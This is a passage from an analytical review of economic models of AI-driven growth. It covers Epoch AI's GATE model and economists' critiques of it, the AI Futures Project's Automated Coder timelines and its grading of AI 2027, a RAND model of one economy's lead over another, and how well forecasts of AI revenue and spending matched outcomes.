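| Changes in the cost of borrowing or selling shares as models improve | How much extra money better AI attracts |

The most useful figure to know may be how much companies spend on inference for research, because outsiders have almost no data on it. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies choose their inputs to minimize cost, one more point on the capability index raises research effort by a fraction γ × s, where s is the share of research spending that goes to inference and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Older studies suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If s were 10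 percent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. To reach the 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration, s would have to be at least 50 percent. The estimates of γ combine studies of different tasks and older models, so new measurements could change this threshold considerably.

Companies could publish much of this without revealing their total budgets. The returns to research depend only on growth rates and spending shares, so percentages would be enough.

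For estimating the link between compute and revenue, how often the data are reported matters more than how precise they are. Quarterly figures from several companies would be more useful than yearly ones, because deliveries and sales sometimes diverge for a few months.

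## What have the models predicted, and how do the predictions compare with events?

Events can prove a forecast wrong, but they test a scenario, which traces what would follow from certain assumptions, only if those assumptions hold. Models of the feedback loop produce both forecasts and scenarios, often in the same chart. For example, Epoch AI treats *GATE*'s results as conditional, but they include dated figures for investment and growth. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 as a story, but included many numbers that it later graded.

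### *GATE*'s default run

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, *GATE*'s planner invests 24 percent of world output in AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. The world economy grows 23 percent in 2027. Growth passes 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, a common definition of explosive growth, once AI can do 50 to 70 percent. Most of the speedup in growth comes over roughly a decade.

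Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, also ran it with three options that make it more cautious. They set the research wedge ξ, which represents benefits that companies cannot capture, to 10. They gave the planner a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks, and they prevented workers from ever changing tasks.

| Version of *GATE* | AI investment in 2025 | Growth |
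|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% of world output | 23% in 2027; over 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated |
| Research wedge | Barely changes | Not reported |
| Research wedge and uncertainty | About 15% of world output | Not reported |
| All three options | Not reported | 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated; over 30% around full automation |

The research wedge has little effect partly because it applies only to research, not to chips. Even for research, with λ at its default of 0.14, a wedge of 10 lowers the planner's estimate of what an extra dollar achieves by only about 28 percent. Uncertainty has a larger effect because it also makes chips look less valuable.

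### Why spend $25 trillion in a year?

The planner invests so much because it expects AI to take over nearly all paid work. Potlogea and Ho put the world's yearly labor compensation at about $50 trillion. If full automation were worth that much a year, bringing it forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion before discounting. The planner also knows that automation will succeed, and it counts the benefits to everyone in the world.

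The simulation allows for paying extremely high prices to add chips quickly. Under the adjustment-cost formula given earlier, spending $20 trillion on chips at the start would add only four to six times as many as spending $200 billion, depending on the starting stock.

The five big American firms spent $381 billion on all capital projects in 2025, about 0.35 percent of world output. *GATE*'s figure for that year is 66 times as much, and 33 times the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect the firms to spend in 2026. Even with the wedge and uncertainty, the planner would have spent over 40 times as much as the firms did in 2025.

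Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap is so large. Investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, doubt that robots will be cheap enough to automate physical work, or just be reluctant to believe in a future so unlike the present. Potlogea and Ho still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But it is at least as much evidence against the model because, as they also suggest, investors may have noticed something the model leaves out.

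*GATE* predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho think is extremely unlikely, but that prediction is for a world that invested $25 trillion in 2025. Actual investment was lower, so slow growth in 2027 would count against the model's investment rule without testing its link between investment and growth. Testing that link would require entering actual spending into the model and comparing the growth it predicts with actual growth. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating *GATE* to real-world data as work still to do.

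Errors in the growth statistics are too small to affect the comparison between predictions and events. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country.

### What economists made of it

The economist Ben Golub reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it. He praised it for treating hardware and software gains separately, and knew of no earlier economic model that did so.

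Golub mainly criticizes *GATE* for holding constant ρ, the parameter for substitution between tasks. The relationship between people and AI is likely to change as AI improves. For example, an AI system that does routine work may at first make an experienced professional more valuable, then later replace or supervise that person. Golub thinks a changing ρ could alter many of the model's results.

On their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin object that *GATE* uses the same substitution parameter, ρ, for every pair of tasks (Benzell and Fradkin, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, 2025). Nobody knows how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. The average across all tasks may also be the wrong number to use, because a few tasks that nothing else can replace could hold back the whole economy even if most tasks are easy to substitute. Benzell therefore advises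 users to choose a strongly negative ρ.

The single planner causes several other problems. It never trains the same model twice, whereas competing labs duplicate much of each other's work. Benzell suggests dividing training compute by five, for five leading labs, but expects this to delay automation by only about a year. That is about right, since a fivefold loss would cause a delay of about eight months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Benzell is more concerned about how the model treats saving. As AI takes over work, income moves from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change total saving by running deficits. He would replace the planner with a saving rate that users can set.

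Golub recommends adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which he considers an easy extension. He also questions the assumption behind the research wedge that companies do too little research, since they may do too much if they race for a monopoly or ignore the risks AI poses to everyone else.

Epoch AI had conceded many of these points in advance. *GATE* acknowledges that a planner cannot represent a lab that holds back a model, or rushes it out, because of its competitors. It also acknowledges that ordering tasks only by difficulty ignores the difference between mental and physical work, and that regulations may reserve some jobs for people. It defends these simplifications mostly on practical grounds, since good measurements of what robots can do don't exist and each addition would make the model harder to solve.

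In *GATE*'s default model, full automation may also require training runs at or beyond the scale where delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training. *GATE* cites a 2024 study that found this limit at about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Full automation there requires 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute. Even with software at its default ceiling, that means at least 10^31.5 FLOP of actual computation, or about a tenth as much if extra inference makes up the difference.

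Some omissions make *GATE* too cautious. AI in the model never invents anything outside computing, so factories and medicine improve only when more workers, human or digital, are available. Potlogea and Ho note that they receive criticism from both directions. They also worry that adding obstacles until growth looked reasonable would mean choosing the answer in advance.

Building the model led its developers to think explosive growth is possible in a wider range of circumstances. They had expected scarce human work to restrain growth more than it did in the model. They argue against being confident either way, such as putting the chance of growth above 30 percent a year this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

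The results are less robust than this suggests, because Epoch AI also chose the ranges that users can explore. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the online version allowed, the world economy still grew 10 percent in 2030. Because users cannot enter assumptions that produce no boom, the model cannot provide much evidence that a boom is likely. Before reading the paper, Benzell and Fradkin gave growth above 20 percent in 2027 about a one in a thousand chance, and reading it barely changed their minds. Fradkin thinks the model is most useful for helping economists and AI researchers understand each other's assumptions.

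### Three routes to one date

The AI Futures Project forecasts only what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, another uses the leading company's revenue, and the third uses the length of tasks AI can complete.

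In a simple version of the coding method, the forecasters assume that u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts u at 2 today, expects u − 1 to double every five months, and thinks an Automated Coder corresponds to a u of 20. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The table shows how the answer changes with other values that the forecasters discuss.

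| Speedup today | Evidence | Months to a 20-fold speedup if u − 1 doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | Low end of a METR study | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2× | High end of the same study | 33 | 23 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | 15 |
| 4× | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | 9 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. Anthropic's surveys found a speedup of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026. But the first figure is a median for 30 heavy users of its coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Some of the increase may come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

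All three methods give similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because the same small team chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose their values before looking at the results, but one of them, Eli Lifland, saw results from the simple coding model before setting his values for it.

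The revenue method requires a guess about how much the leading company will earn when it builds an Automated Coder, and nobody has any data on that. If revenue grows sixfold a year, raising the guess tenfold makes the predicted date about 15 months later. The methods also share the same underlying model, with the same assumptions about future compute, so an error there would move all three dates together.

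The forecasters adjust the model's results by judgment. One of them considers his model results overconfident, so he lowers the chance of an Automated Coder from 70 to 60 percent by January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 percent by January 2035. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He made a similar correction to the team's previous model, moving the date for a slightly more capable system from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date was better.

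AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is easier to check because it gave figures for particular dates. Its creators' own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By mid-2026, their estimate was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

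When growth is somewhat slower than predicted, the level reached can be much lower than predicted. If the scenario predicted tenfold growth in a year, growth at 75 percent of that pace would be only 5.6-fold. The effect on dates is smaller. AI 2027 predicted full automation of coding about 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. At 90 percent of the predicted pace, it would arrive around March 2027, at 70 percent around October, and at 60 percent in early 2028.

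Some of the measured delay comes from revised estimates. The forecasters now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. The scenario also expected China's government to combine the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened.

Revenue is the clearest exception. The AI Futures Project reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. This is hard to reconcile with any model in which revenue depends only on capability, because capability was behind schedule while revenue was ahead. Customers evidently paid more for a given level of capability than the scenario assumed.

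### Two economies and one lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, applies the loop to competition between two economies. The model, published by the research organization RAND, asks whether an early lead in AI fades or grows. It measures each lead as a gap, the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. When a shortage of hardware limits how widely AI can be used, the main equations are:

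change in technology gap = λ_x × technology gap + β × hardware gap

change in hardware gap = λ_h × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The two λ parameters are negative if leads fade by themselves, as they do when rivals copy technology or build their own data centers. The parameter β measures how much an economy learns from using AI, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The income gap grows with both other gaps.

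If λ_x is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement and the lead grows. If both technology and hardware leads fade by themselves, the overall lead can still grow, provided that:

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

Suppose both leads fade by 20 percent a year and β is 0.9, a very high value. The lead then grows only if μ is above about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 3.6 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure. The five big American firms' forecast spending for 2026 equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, so on these assumptions an American lead would fade. If spending were 10 percent of GDP, a twofold lead would eventually take about four and a half years to become fourfold.

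Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen parameters. The table averages the runs in which ordinary capital adjusts quickly and slowly.

| Length of head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100 times the follower's income | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
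| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start makes the outcome more extreme but has almost no effect on whether the lead fades. In the runs where the lead grows without reaching 100-fold, the leader ends up, on average, only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

These percentages depend on ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The range for λ_x runs from −0.3 to 0.5, which means AI should speed up its own improvement in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. It did so in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The gap therefore reached that size in nearly 80 percent of the runs where AI sped up its own improvement, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who thinks such self-improvement is unlikely should expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the table shows.

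Spending income on hardware was the main cause of a 100-fold gap in only 80 runs. These gaps usually took longer to develop, and they were easier to prevent. In one test, once the leader was five times richer, the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and ability to expand. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the runs with it.

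Sytsma presents the results as an exploration of possible mechanisms, not a forecast. The model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly and works reliably, and there are no data for estimating β.

### Forecasts of revenue and spending

Until the middle of 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast money would flow through the loop. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes an AI Digest survey on AI progress in 2025. Participants' forecasts of the leading AI companies' combined revenue were about half the actual figure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold that year, so an error of that size is like expecting about 2.3-fold growth.

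| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI 2027: first AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI Digest survey: leading companies' revenue in 2025 | About half the outcome | About twice the forecast |
| Analysts in January 2026: big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 | $485 billion | $777 billion |
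| AI Futures Project in 2026: current growth of the leading company's revenue | 5–7× a year | 2.4× a year, August to October |

The last row shows an error in the other direction, but it covers only three months, and Anthropic's growth had picked up again by October.

Compute has been easier to predict than revenue. The AI Futures Project found that compute growth in 2025 was mostly on pace with the forecast in AI 2027. Companies order compute so far ahead that forecasters can see much of the next year's supply, but they have no comparable information about next year's customers.

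The long-run forecasts of economic growth are much further apart, and most are still untested. Coey cites Jones and Tonetti's estimate that AI will raise output by about 4 percent by 2040. Wachter and Wachter cite economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. In their own scenarios, AI adds 5 to 58 percent to GDP by around 2030.
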